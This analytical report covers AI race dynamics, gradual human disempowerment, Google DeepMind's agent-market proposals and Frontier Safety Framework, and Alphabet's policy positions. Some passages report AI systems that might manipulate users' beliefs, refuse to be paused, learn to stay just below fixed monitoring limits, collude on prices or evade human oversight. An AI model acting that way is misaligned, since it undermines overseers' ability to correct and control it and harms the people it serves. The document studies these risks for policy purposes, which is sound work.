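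The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. The game also left out the shared disaster that makes an AI race worrying, because unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them. Still, the experiment suggests that one careless developer can make others careless even if none of them particularly likes risk.

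The clearest industry example is OpenAI's safety testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for tests from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, drawing on the same report, said testing time had fallen from six months for GPT-4 to sometimes less than a week for newer models. It linked the change to competition from Google, Meta and xAI.

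Both articles rely on one newspaper's reporting, and shorter tests aren't always worse, since automation can speed them up. Even so, a cut from six months to under a week is large, and one tester called it "reckless". Days later, OpenAI also revised its safety framework and no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). That loosened a commitment, but competition wasn't necessarily the reason.

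The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, wrote that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models) in February under competitive pressure. This is one news site's judgement about Anthropic's motives, so it is weak evidence of the cause. Voss also reported that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August after researchers rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under the company's own framework. OpenAI accepted this delay while its rivals kept going, and it annoyed business customers by cutting some of them off in the middle of tasks.

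In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say that the race might be impossible to reconcile with safety. They know the pressures well, but they also have a reason to exaggerate them, because developers can't be blamed for going fast if none of them can slow down. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that competition shortens some safety work, but it doesn't show by how much, or how often a developer resists.

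### What a policy would have to change

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* gives a simple rule for when caution pays. Let *p* be the probability that a firm's rival will be careful. The firm should be careful too if

*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

where *a* is its payoff if both firms are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone rushes and *d* if both rush. A policy can therefore help by raising *p*, *a* or *b*, or by lowering *c* or *d*. These are the paper's five conditions for cooperation: more trust, more to gain from caution on all sides, less to lose from being the only careful firm, less to gain from being the only careless one, and worse results when everyone rushes.

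In the two-firm example, trust alone doesn't make firms careful, because even a firm that is certain its rival will be careful gets a payoff of 81 from rushing and only 49.5 from caution. A fine for rushing of more than about 35 would make caution the better choice whatever the rival does. With a fine of 33, caution is better only if a firm thinks its rival is more than 58% likely to be careful, so audits and openness about safety work become valuable. Unlike damages, the fine applies even if no disaster has happened, but inspectors have to be able to recognise rushing.

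Regulators could also make speed less useful. If rushing raised a firm's chance of winning from 50% to only 54%, both firms would do better by being careful, even without a fine. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a law that would work roughly this way. Developers would give an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model, and could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might grow to 90. Developers would gain much less by skipping tests, because they would have to wait just as long.

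Reducing hostility would also help, but it would have to fall a long way. In the example, caution is the best response to a careful rival only if each firm values the other's safe success at about 80 out of 100. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. A developer can do some of this alone. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did, and to help that project instead. The 2026 pacing proposals, including Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, are meant to get several developers to hold back together.

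Voluntary schemes seem to need an enforcer. Askell and colleagues compare the US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. Experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can punish violations.

No such regulator exists between countries, and a national rule leaves foreign developers free to rush. Stafford and Trager (2022) found in *The IAEA Solution* that rivals can sometimes reduce the risk if the one that is behind agrees to give up a dangerous technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. This bargain can enforce itself because each side would lose something if it collapsed.

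## How could people lose influence without any AI system misbehaving?

The race models all include a point at which somebody's AI system might cause a disaster, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how AI systems could spend decades doing what their users ask and people could still end up with little say over how their societies work. David Krueger, one of the paper's six authors, had argued two years earlier that most existential risk from AI is structural.

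### The argument, premise by premise

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, but that nothing guarantees they always will. People influence these systems deliberately by voting, protesting and choosing what to buy, and also simply by being needed. An employer has to offer wages that somebody will accept. A government that wants soldiers and tax revenue needs a reasonably healthy and educated population, and officials who are willing to carry out its orders. Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to overlook how much depends on being needed, because every society so far has needed its people.

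Their next premise is that AI could replace human participation in almost every role, including those of manager, official, artist and friend. A weaver who lost work to a power loom could look for a job that looms couldn't do. If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly everything, that will include most new jobs.

Competition then rewards whoever replaces people first. A firm that keeps its human staff has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to a faster one. One firm's restraint changes little because its rivals take its customers, as in a race between developers.

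As institutions rely less on people, people's deliberate influence also weakens. A strike achieves little if the machines keep working, and consumer choice matters less if households do a smaller share of the spending. Institutions can then drift away from what people want. Some already have bad incentives, and AI would help them act on them more effectively. For example, a company that profits from keeping people on their phones could get much better at it.

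The last premise is that the economy, culture and the state affect one another. People often use one to correct another, as when voters demand labour laws or journalists expose a corrupt minister. If people lose influence in all three at once, they can no longer make these corrections. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in human extinction, since people need land and energy that a largely automated economy might put to other uses.

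That ending is much more speculative than the earlier steps. *Gradual Disempowerment* also leaves room for confusion between relying on AI and losing power to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the two by counting people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A country that lets AI run its power grid is dependent on AI, but it isn't disempowered if its citizens can still vote to change how the grid works.

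### A government that no longer needs its workers

Taxes show how the three domains interact. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, report that about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. Suppose a country starts from the same position, collecting 75 from wages and 25 from everything else. Over 20 years, firms replace most of their staff with AI. Taxes on wages fall to 25, but taxes on AI companies grow so much that other revenue reaches 125. The government now has 150 to spend instead of 100, and it may well provide better public services. But it depends on different people, as shown by how much of its revenue it would lose in two situations:

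| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A strike halts half of all paid work | 37.5% | 8% |
| Companies that pay half of all other taxes leave the country | 12.5% | 42% |

The change begins in the economy. An insurer, for example, replaces its claims staff with AI because a rival has done so and cut its prices. Thousands of other firms make similar decisions, and companies increasingly sell to one another instead of to households.

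This changes the government's incentives. Training nurses used to pay for itself partly through the taxes on their wages, but providing cheap electricity to data centres now brings in more revenue. The government also automates its tax office, courts and police, which leaves fewer officials who could refuse an unjust order. None of this requires corruption, since a minister who wants to fund hospitals has a good reason to keep the AI companies happy.

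Meanwhile, AI systems produce most of the news and entertainment, and keep many people company. AI companies pay for campaigns that accurately warn that limits on automation would threaten public services. Children grow up without expecting to work and come to see human decisions as slow and amateurish. Fewer voters ask for limits, so firms automate faster and the government depends on them even more.

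The example may overstate government revenue. In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues point out that most OECD countries tax labour income much more heavily than capital income. Unless governments change their tax systems, their revenue could fall even as their economies grow.

Some governments already get their revenue mainly from oil instead of their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses these "rentier states" as a warning, and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but have little power over their rulers. These two countries are a better warning than the paper suggests, because they show that a government can look after people without giving them much influence.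 The outcome isn't inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

### Why aligned AI wouldn't necessarily prevent this

Every AI system in the example does its job. The insurer's system cuts costs, and the tax office's collects taxes. Shah and colleagues would not call any of them misaligned, and the example involves no malicious user or sudden mistake. But even if each system is aligned, people could still lose bargaining power when millions of obedient systems replace them.

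Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks that giving everyone a loyal AI adviser would help, but not enough, because people aren't the only agents in the world. Kulveit's illustrative example gives individuals 60% of the world's agency, and corporations and states 20% each. If AI made each individual twice as effective and each organisation ten times as effective, everyone would be better at getting what they want, but individuals' share would fall to 23%.

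Organisations might well gain more from AI than individuals do, because until now they have had to work through human staff, who are slow and sometimes disobey. A person with a brilliant AI adviser still has limited time each day to listen to it.

People may also prefer advisers that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might be distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, so a company that trained its model to please users could make the problem worse.

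The study measured individual conversations, so it provides little direct evidence about who controls an economy, but it does suggest a link. People will probably compete with AI users before they compete with AI working alone. If AI users win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects their own values less well, then more and more important work will drift from human values while people are still nominally in charge.

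### Would people keep their property and votes?

In a detailed critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that people might stop earning wages but points out that they would still own things. If AI systems aren't paid, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. AI can invest people's money for them, and governments can tax anything AI systems do earn. People with money would also still decide which films and books make a profit. Davidson therefore expects wealth to become concentrated among fewer people, without humanity as a whole losing control.

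The argument has a gap, because people can lose their wages and still keep their property. But many people own very little. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them, and someone who lives entirely on dividends has no other income if the state stops enforcing them. Even secure property may not preserve much influence. Suppose capital earns 10% a year, and a household spends half of its return while a large investor reinvests everything. After 30 years the household is more than four times as rich, but its wealth relative to the investor's has fallen by three quarters.

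Votes raise a similar problem, since formal authority can outlast the power behind it. Britain's tax office still collects revenue on behalf of His Majesty, who has no say in how the government spends it. However, the British monarchy lost its power through open conflict rather than a quiet drift. Parliament's side beheaded one king and drove another into exile. The people who now hold power might also fight to keep it.

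Davidson makes this point about today's leaders, the few dozen people who control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If alignment is solved, they can ask a truthful AI whether they are about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to agree on a response. Davidson guesses that humanity as a whole is ten times less likely to lose power this way than through extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

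Those leaders may have less freedom than this suggests. A chief executive who insists on reviewing every decision could lose customers to a rival who doesn't, and a president who slows down the army's AI could lose a war. Still, Davidson is probably right that a small elite would keep its influence longer than everyone else, because a few dozen people can coordinate much more easily than thousands of firms. Davidson also agrees that power could become concentrated without anyone trying to seize it, if elites didn't intervene in markets and cultural change. Some of the disagreement is therefore about who loses influence rather than whether the mechanism works.

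Davidson also tried to make the best case for the view he was criticising, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and their systems don't seek power but are slightly misaligned. People get used to letting AI pursue its own goals with some of their resources, and choose assistants that play down the long-term consequences. Cautious people use less AI and fall behind. Davidson doubts that alignment would stay this mediocre for long, because millions of AI systems would be working on improving it.

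A more basic objection is that handing decisions to AI might be good. People are often selfish and incompetent, and Davidson thinks that refusing to let well-aligned AI take over could be a grave mistake. This seems right for many decisions, as long as people can take back control of them. Handing over the power to choose who makes decisions is much harder to justify.

### Is slow change easier to stop?

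Davidson suggests leaving much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, because people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have better AI to help them. Shah and colleagues similarly assume there is plenty of time to counteract structural risks.

But people can notice a problem and still be unable to fix it. In the tax example, the strike that once threatened 37.5% of the government's revenue eventually threatens only 8%. If workers wait until the harm is obvious, they will have lost much of their ability to make anyone respond. The companies that benefit will also have more money to spend on politics.

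But the drift could provoke resistance while people still have that power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could interrupt that progress, since people who have lost their jobs can still vote for a government that promises to slow automation. Resistance might therefore succeed if it comes early but would fail later, which is a good reason not to postpone the work.

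The drift might also never begin. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, argues that most workers displaced by AI will move into new occupations, as workers did in earlier waves of automation (ITIF 2026). It thinks the tax base would erode only if labour's share of income fell dramatically and stayed low for many years. The earlier waves support this argument only if people remain better than AI at enough of the new work.

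### What the labour share can and can't show

Labour's share of income has been falling in the United States. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Another official measure, which covers nonfarm businesses, fell to 52.8% in the second quarter. It was mostly between 60% and 66% after the Second World War, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026).

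These figures don't by themselves show that AI is disempowering people. The long decline began in the early 2000s, well before modern AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, wrote in a note covered by Fortune that the productivity gains behind the gap between pay and profits largely predate the AI boom. Economists at the New York Fed also found, in *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), that the fall since the pandemic resembled earlier ones.

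Economists also disagree about what the figures measure. DiSalvo and York calculate in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* that capital receives only 17% to 24% of gross income. Long (2026) notes in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* that the income that doesn't go to wages includes sales taxes and the rent that homeowners save by living in their own homes. Long adds that from early 2015 to early 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68% and after-tax corporate profits by 113%, but dividends and interest grew by only 52%, because companies kept much of their profit to reinvest. The slower growth in dividends and interest is weaker evidence than Long suggests, since reinvested profits still belong to shareholders.

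A fall in labour's share of income also doesn't mean falling pay, because wages can rise while profits rise faster. More importantly, income isn't the same as influence. A pensioner with no wages can have as much say in an election as a surgeon, and many Black Americans in the South could not vote in the 1950s, when labour's share was high.

The decline in the labor share could still be an early warning. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* argues that the decline matters even after correcting for measurement problems, because it has continued while unemployment is low. Workers could once bargain for a bigger share when unemployment was low. If they no longer can, they have lost some influence, whether or not AI is the reason.

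### Policies that would address the mechanism

One group of policies would spread income or ownership, so that people have resources even if nobody needs their work. Korinek and Lockwood suggest public funds that invest in AI companies, and broader private ownership of those companies. They also mention windfall clauses, in which a company promises to share its gains if it makes a transformative breakthrough. These are voluntary, so one company's clause would not change its competitors' incentives. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) proposes "social automation funds" and cites research suggesting that a public wealth fund can redistribute capital income with less economic damage than very high income taxes.

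A fund controlled by the government could turn the country into a rentier state, where ministers have plenty of money and little need for their citizens. Shares that citizens own personally, with voting rights, would be safer. A tax on AI output has the same weakness as a government fund. The token-tax paper warns that governments will neglect their citizens once they depend on AI revenue, but its own tax would also create that dependence. The paper does argue that governments should pass the tax before their incentives change.

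Korinek and Lockwood mainly recommend shifting taxes from labour to consumption. One advantage, which they don't emphasise, is that a government that relies on taxing consumption needs people who can afford to buy things. A consumption tax would stop working if AI systems eventually ran companies by themselves and reinvested nearly everything, because there would be little human consumption to tax. In that case, they would tax the AI systems' accumulation of resources directly. Their technical paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, treats this as a harvesting problem, where taking more now leaves less to grow for later.

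Another approach is to reserve certain decisions for people, particularly in government. Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI autonomy in some areas and restricting AI systems' ability to own assets. A law could, for example, require a human judge to decide every prison sentence. But a judge who has two minutes to approve each AI recommendation isn't really deciding, so the law would also have to give judges enough time and information to disagree. Such rules make government slower, so countries that compete militarily may be reluctant to adopt them alone.

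Governments would also need to measure human influence to know whether any of this works. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision, how much popular content they create and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture and presents it as the starting point of the process. Its evidence is thin, however. It claims that social media algorithms have already shifted elections, which researchers still dispute, and it cites work from 2014 to support this.

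A measure can also mislead if people rely on it too much. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) studies AI systems designed to increase a mathematical measure of human power. The paper found that such a system might manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to let them pause it. It didn't examine people's ability to influence one another, which makes up most of politics. A cruder but possibly more useful test for governments is how often they change course when most of their citizens want them to.

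## Does Google DeepMind address structural risks outside the paper?

Since April 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers have worked on one part of structural risk, the harm that large numbers of interacting AI agents could cause. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence, such as searching the web, running code or buying things. Google DeepMind's safety rules deal with structural risks only indirectly. For much of 2025, they also included a warning that how cautious Google is might depend on how cautious its competitors are.

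### AGI as a network

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI might first appear as a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. It calls this "patchwork AGI". All five authors work at Google DeepMind, and one, Sébastien Krier, also co-wrote the April paper.

Their example is a financial report. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to find news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and profit figures, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and A summarises the results. None of the four could have written the report alone. A much larger network, with enough different skills, might be able to do almost anything a person can.

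The paper predicts that economics will push in this direction. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses have a reason to use cheaper, specialised agents and software that sends each task to the right one. Shared communication standards then let agents find and hire one another; the paper names Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's own Agent2Agent. If these standards make connecting agents almost effortless, the network could grow faster than the safety measures around it. Google is therefore helping to build the infrastructure its researchers are worried about, although they also want common standards, provided that they include safety.

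Testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal dangers that come from how agents interact. Tomašev and colleagues point to economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by watching the market, without communicating. A patchwork AGI, made up of many agents, might also arrive unnoticed because no single system would cross a threshold. Tomašev's team suggests watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters that could become "intelligence cores".

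### A market with safety rules

They propose making agents trade inside a controlled market, an idea from *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper led by Tomašev. That paper classifies agent economies by whether somebody designed them and by how easily their effects spread to the human economy. The default is an economy that nobody designed and that has no barriers, so a crash among agents could quickly spread to the human economy. A designed market could contain the damage. Agents meant for high-risk sectors might first have to perform well in a sealed version of the market.

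*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes four layers of defence for a market of AI agents. The first is the market's own rules. The second is a set of minimum standards that agents must meet before they can enter, such as resisting manipulation and shutting down reliably when told to. The third is monitoring by human overseers, helped by software. The fourth comes from outside the market, where governments and private bodies provide liability rules, insurance and international agreements.

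Under the market rules, every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof log would record its actions. Before a high-stakes task, an agent would pay a deposit that it would lose if it behaved maliciously or negligently. Automatic controls would respond to warning signs such as a sudden jump in transactions, first by making trades more expensive and then, if necessary, by pausing all non-essential activity. Some of the triggers would be secret, because agents might learn to stay just below any fixed limit.

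Tomašev and colleagues also describe a race to the bottom among agents. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. They propose safety certificates, which customers might pay extra for, and taxes on actions that harm others. Certificates help when customers bear the harm themselves, while taxes also work when other people do. Suppose a careful agent charges $1.20 for a task and causes an average of $0.05 of harm, while a careless one charges $1.00 and causes $0.50. If customers suffer the harm but can't tell the agents apart, they will buy the cheaper service. With a certificate, they can see that paying $0.20 more saves them an average of $0.45 in harm. But if strangers suffer the harm, selfish customers have no reason to pay extra for a certified agent. A tax equal to the average harm would raise the prices to $1.25 and $1.50, making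 the careful agent cheaper in both cases.

Someone has to estimate the harm before setting a fee. The paper's most detailed example is a fee for adding text to a database that many agents share. An agent whose text is 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because redundant entries make searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. Software can measure redundancy fairly well. It is much harder to calculate how much one transaction adds to the risk of a market-wide crash, and the paper acknowledges that costs and risks cannot always be estimated in advance.

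The paper reports no experiment and says that many of the measures still need to be developed. A bigger weakness is that the market only works if companies use it. Agents inside it would pay taxes and deposits and wait for people to approve important actions, while a competitor's agents outside it would not. A company that joined alone could lose its customers, which is the problem the market was supposed to solve. The paper calls for international agreements to prevent safe havens but doesn't explain how rival countries would reach them.

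This paper treats power concentration more seriously than the April paper did. It proposes preventing any agent, group of agents or company that owns agents from gathering too much power and computing capacity inside the market. It also warns that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the body that enforces the rules. The proposed limits wouldn't cover power that a company holds outside the market, for instance by owning the data centres.

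The paper also comes close to discussing gradual disempowerment. In one scenario, agents set the goals and hire people only for narrow or physical tasks. In the view of Kulveit and his co-authors, people in that position would already have lost much of their influence. Tomašev and colleagues treat the scenario mainly as a challenge for containment and oversight. Their market might keep such an economy stable, but people could still have little say in it.

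In June 2026, Google DeepMind offered $10 million for research on what happens when millions of agents interact without supervision, according to *Google DeepMind tiene miedo de sus propios agentes* (2026), a Spanish blog post by TIC's en la Web that relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The post paraphrases Shah as warning of fraud, cyberattacks and malicious instructions that researchers can't predict by studying one model in a laboratory. These are mostly cases of misuse that get worse as agents interact, so the programme may overlap only partly with structural risk. The blogger found the timing odd because Google had recently used its developer conference to promote agents that negotiate with one another.

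### What triggers the safety rules

The Frontier Safety Framework, not any of this research, determines whether Google can release a model. The framework sets out Google DeepMind's published rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and adding protections. The laboratory's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions, the latest being 3.1, from April 2026.

The rules centre on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. Google tests a new model before its first external release, and sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels to get some warning. If a model reaches a critical level, staff add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must agree before the model goes to outside users and, for the levels that concern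 AI research, before staff use it for high-risk work.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has five critical levels. It also recommends how strongly developers should protect each model's weights against theft or tampering, with higher numbers meaning stronger security:

| Area | What a model at the critical level can do or has done | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add to severe harm | 2+ |
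| Cyberattacks | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add to severe harm | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add to severe harm | 2+ |
| Speeding up AI research | Has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | 3 |
| Automating AI research | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost | 4 |

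There are also two lower "tracked" levels, one for weapons and one for models that might be able to evade human oversight.

No structural risk triggers action by itself. Version 3.1 is the first to mention structural risks by name, but only to explain why AI research matters, since models that speed up or automate that research could make misuse, misalignment and structural risks more severe. The required response is still to protect the model and control how people use it. That would help against theft of the model, but it would do little about a race in which every developer uses its own model to go faster.

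The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* listed a broader approach to AI research risks as future work. Google DeepMind wrote that these risks might require measures "beyond security and deployment mitigations" so that social institutions could keep adapting as AI development accelerated, and said it was actively researching how to respond. This describes a structural problem fairly well. But the later versions, 3.0 and 3.1, have no future work section and don't include the broader measures. The research may have continued elsewhere, but it hasn't led to a new rule.

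The trigger for accelerated research has also become vaguer. The first version gave the example of making algorithmic progress three times as fast. The second suggested doubling the rate of AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024. Since September 2025 the rule has only required a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Without a fixed baseline, several years of gradual acceleration could look normal. In October 2026 Google found that AI had not significantly accelerated its research from end to end. This implies that the trigger hadn't been reached, but that conclusion depends partly on which years Google used for comparison.

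A patchwork AGI could also go undetected under these rules. Version 3.1 treats a model that reaches none of its levels as an acceptable risk for further development and release. Google tries to test models with the tools and software that people are likely to add to them, which should catch some dangerous systems built around a single Gemini model. But it can't easily test a network that combines Gemini with other companies' agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring the network itself, but the framework contains no equivalent.

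### The clause about other developers

The Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to addressing race dynamics in a few sentences of its introduction. The first version, from May 2024, had no such passage. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that some protections lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly, and that its own adoption of the framework would protect society only if all relevant organisations did something similar. It added that its adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

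This clause is about racing between developers. In the first part, Google admits that one developer's caution can't solve the problem, an argument Shah and colleagues repeated two months later. In the second part, Google makes its own caution conditional, which allowed it to be less cautious if its rivals rushed, as in the two-firm race.

The first part is true of some protections but too strong as a general claim. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models, and thieves have a 10% chance per year of stealing each one, independently of the others. The chance that they steal at least one in a year is about 27%. If one developer reduces its risk to 1%, the total falls to about 20%. If all three do, it falls to 3%. Joint action is far better, but the developer that acted alone still removed about a quarter of the risk. It would achieve much less if the thieves moved on to the easiest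 target.

Conditional caution can be useful, because a developer that promises to adopt strong security if its rivals do gives them a reason to agree, as long as everyone can check compliance. But the words "may depend" in the 2025 clause didn't commit Google to adopting the rules if others did, and the clause didn't define what counted as a similar protocol or which organisations counted. Rivals therefore couldn't rely on it, while Google could have used it to justify lowering its standards.

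The wording changed in September 2025, when version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped the sentence about its own adoption. The commitment to pause had already become weaker:

| Version | If protections aren't ready | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Google would pause deployment or development, or add other protocols | No clause |
| 2.0, February 2025 | A pause is one possible response | Society benefits only if all adopt similar protections, and Google's adoption may depend on theirs |
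| 3.0, September 2025 | No external release until an internal body approves the safety case | Society benefits only if all adopt similar protections |
| 3.1, April 2026 | No external release until an internal body accepts the remaining risk | Same as 3.0 |

Google DeepMind's 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework* allowed for either a pause or extra measures to keep unprotected models from reaching critical capability levels or being deployed at those levels. The latest two versions don't explicitly mention pausing development, although weak security can still be a reason against further development.

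Removing the conditional sentence was an improvement, but the detailed rules still contain the condition. Under version 3.1, Google can consider other companies' safeguards when it decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. Google reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if similar models with few protections are already public. It can also accept a lower level of security than it recommends if others apply that level to comparable models.

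Version 2.0 had also allowed Google to adjust its security recommendations in light of other models, but its example was widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Since version 3.0, the example has been publicly available models with weaker security. The example used to justify relaxing security because a competitor's model seemed harmless, and now does so because the competitor protects its model less.

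Google's reasoning is sound for a single release, because blocking criminals on Gemini achieves little if they can already get what they want from a competitor. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for everybody. The rules for models that accelerate AI research are somewhat stricter, because they don't list competitors' safeguards as a reason to accept weaker deployment controls. They do still allow comparison with competitors on security.

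### From the laboratory to governments

The agent papers place no obligations on anyone, including Google. The framework constrains the company, but Google wrote it, can change it and judges its own compliance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomed the stronger security standard but found the new governance section thin and external accountability limited. Outsiders do have some role, since the Gemini 4 Argon report includes independent safety testing.

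The framework is also closer to company policy. Google DeepMind thanked Kent Walker, who is in the management chain for Google's lobbying, for contributing to the version that introduced the race clause. The people who decide what Google asks of governments could therefore have known that the laboratory considered its own safeguards insufficient.

Under the framework, if a model reaches a critical level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to tell the appropriate authorities where this would help. It may share test results and its plans for reducing the danger. This could give officials useful warning, but it concerns one model at a time and involves no request to change the rules for anyone.

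Google DeepMind has addressed policymakers more directly on agents. On 18 June 2026, it announced *Three Layers of Agent Security*, a technical framework for policymakers (Google DeepMind, 2026). The framework covers the security of individual agents, of systems with many agents, and of the wider network of organisations that must defend against attacks. In the announcement, the company calls agent security a shared responsibility and favours common practices and standards. In April 2025, Dragan and colleagues similarly hoped to build international consensus through talks with policymakers, and to develop best practices with competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

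Common standards could help, but voluntary ones may not be enough. Google DeepMind's strongest recommendation of this sort is level 4 security for models that can automate AI research. The laboratory says that the whole field must adopt it and accepts that it may substantially slow innovation. A company could avoid that slowdown by ignoring the recommendation.

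## What do Alphabet's policy positions say about these harms?

Google has asked the US government for several rules that would bind every developer. Most of them are in a white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, which Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, published on 25 June 2026. Google separates frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, from "widely-deployed AI" such as everyday chatbots. It wants a new regulator for frontier AI that would deal mainly with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It wants the federal government to apply existing laws to everything else and amend them where specific harms appear.

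Most of the structural risks that Shah and colleagues list would fall under existing law. Gondwe (2026) objects in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that such laws usually depend on identifying a specific act, an injured person and a responsible institution. In one example, managers use software to rank applicants, assign shifts and recommend dismissals. Each decision may seem small, but together they change who has power at work and who can challenge it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a similar complaint about policies that concentrate on the last step before a harm. The objection isn't decisive, because existing law includes tax and labour law, which governments have used to change whole industries. Its force depends largely on which amendments Google supports.

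The table below shows whether Alphabet's policy positions address each harm, work against reducing it or are silent on it. Two entries come from Google's *Responsible AI*, a February 2025 blog post by Hassabis and James Manyika, another Google executive. Google responds to many consultations, so it may have covered some of the "silent" subjects elsewhere.

| Harm | Position | Speaker and date | Result |
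|---|---|---|---|
| Lost work and income | Fund training now, and strengthen unemployment insurance if AI raises unemployment | Google, June 2026 | Silent on why firms replace people |
| AI companions | Limit features that make children dependent | Google, June 2026 | Addresses for children, silent for adults |
| Trust in information | Require watermarks and records of origin | Google, June 2026 | Addresses |
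| Inequality | No measure on wealth | Google, June 2026 | Silent |
| Surveillance | No request to governments, but Google dropped its own pledge | Hassabis and Manyika, February 2025 | Silent |
| Strain on democracies | Nothing beyond watermarks | Google, June 2026 | Silent |
| One assistant for moral decisions | None | Google, June 2026 | Silent |
| Possible AI consciousness | Require notices telling children that chatbots are not sentient | Google, June 2026 | Works against, slightly |
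| Attack and defence: criminals | Set common safety standards for frontier models | Google, June 2026 | Addresses, weakly at first |
| Attack and defence: rival states | Democracies should lead in AI | Hassabis and Manyika, February 2025 | Works against |

### Work, pay and inequality

Google expects AI to create some jobs, replace others and change most, as electrification and computers did. Because the effects are uncertain, it mainly wants better information, and it promises to share data on how people use its AI tools at work. It also supports public funding for employer-run training. If evidence shows that AI is raising unemployment, Google thinks the government may need to strengthen unemployment insurance. Its suggestions include benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and broader wage insurance, which typically replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid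 job.

The training proposal addresses a structural problem. An employer that trains its staff may lose them to a competitor that spent nothing on training, so companies tend to train too little. Google wants policy to encourage training despite this risk. Kulveit and colleagues describe a different problem, in which competition pushes every firm to reduce its need for people.

Unemployment insurance would help people who lose their jobs, but it wouldn't change a firm's reasons for replacing them. Google's trigger could also come too late, because displaced workers who quickly find worse jobs may lose much of their bargaining power without unemployment ever rising.

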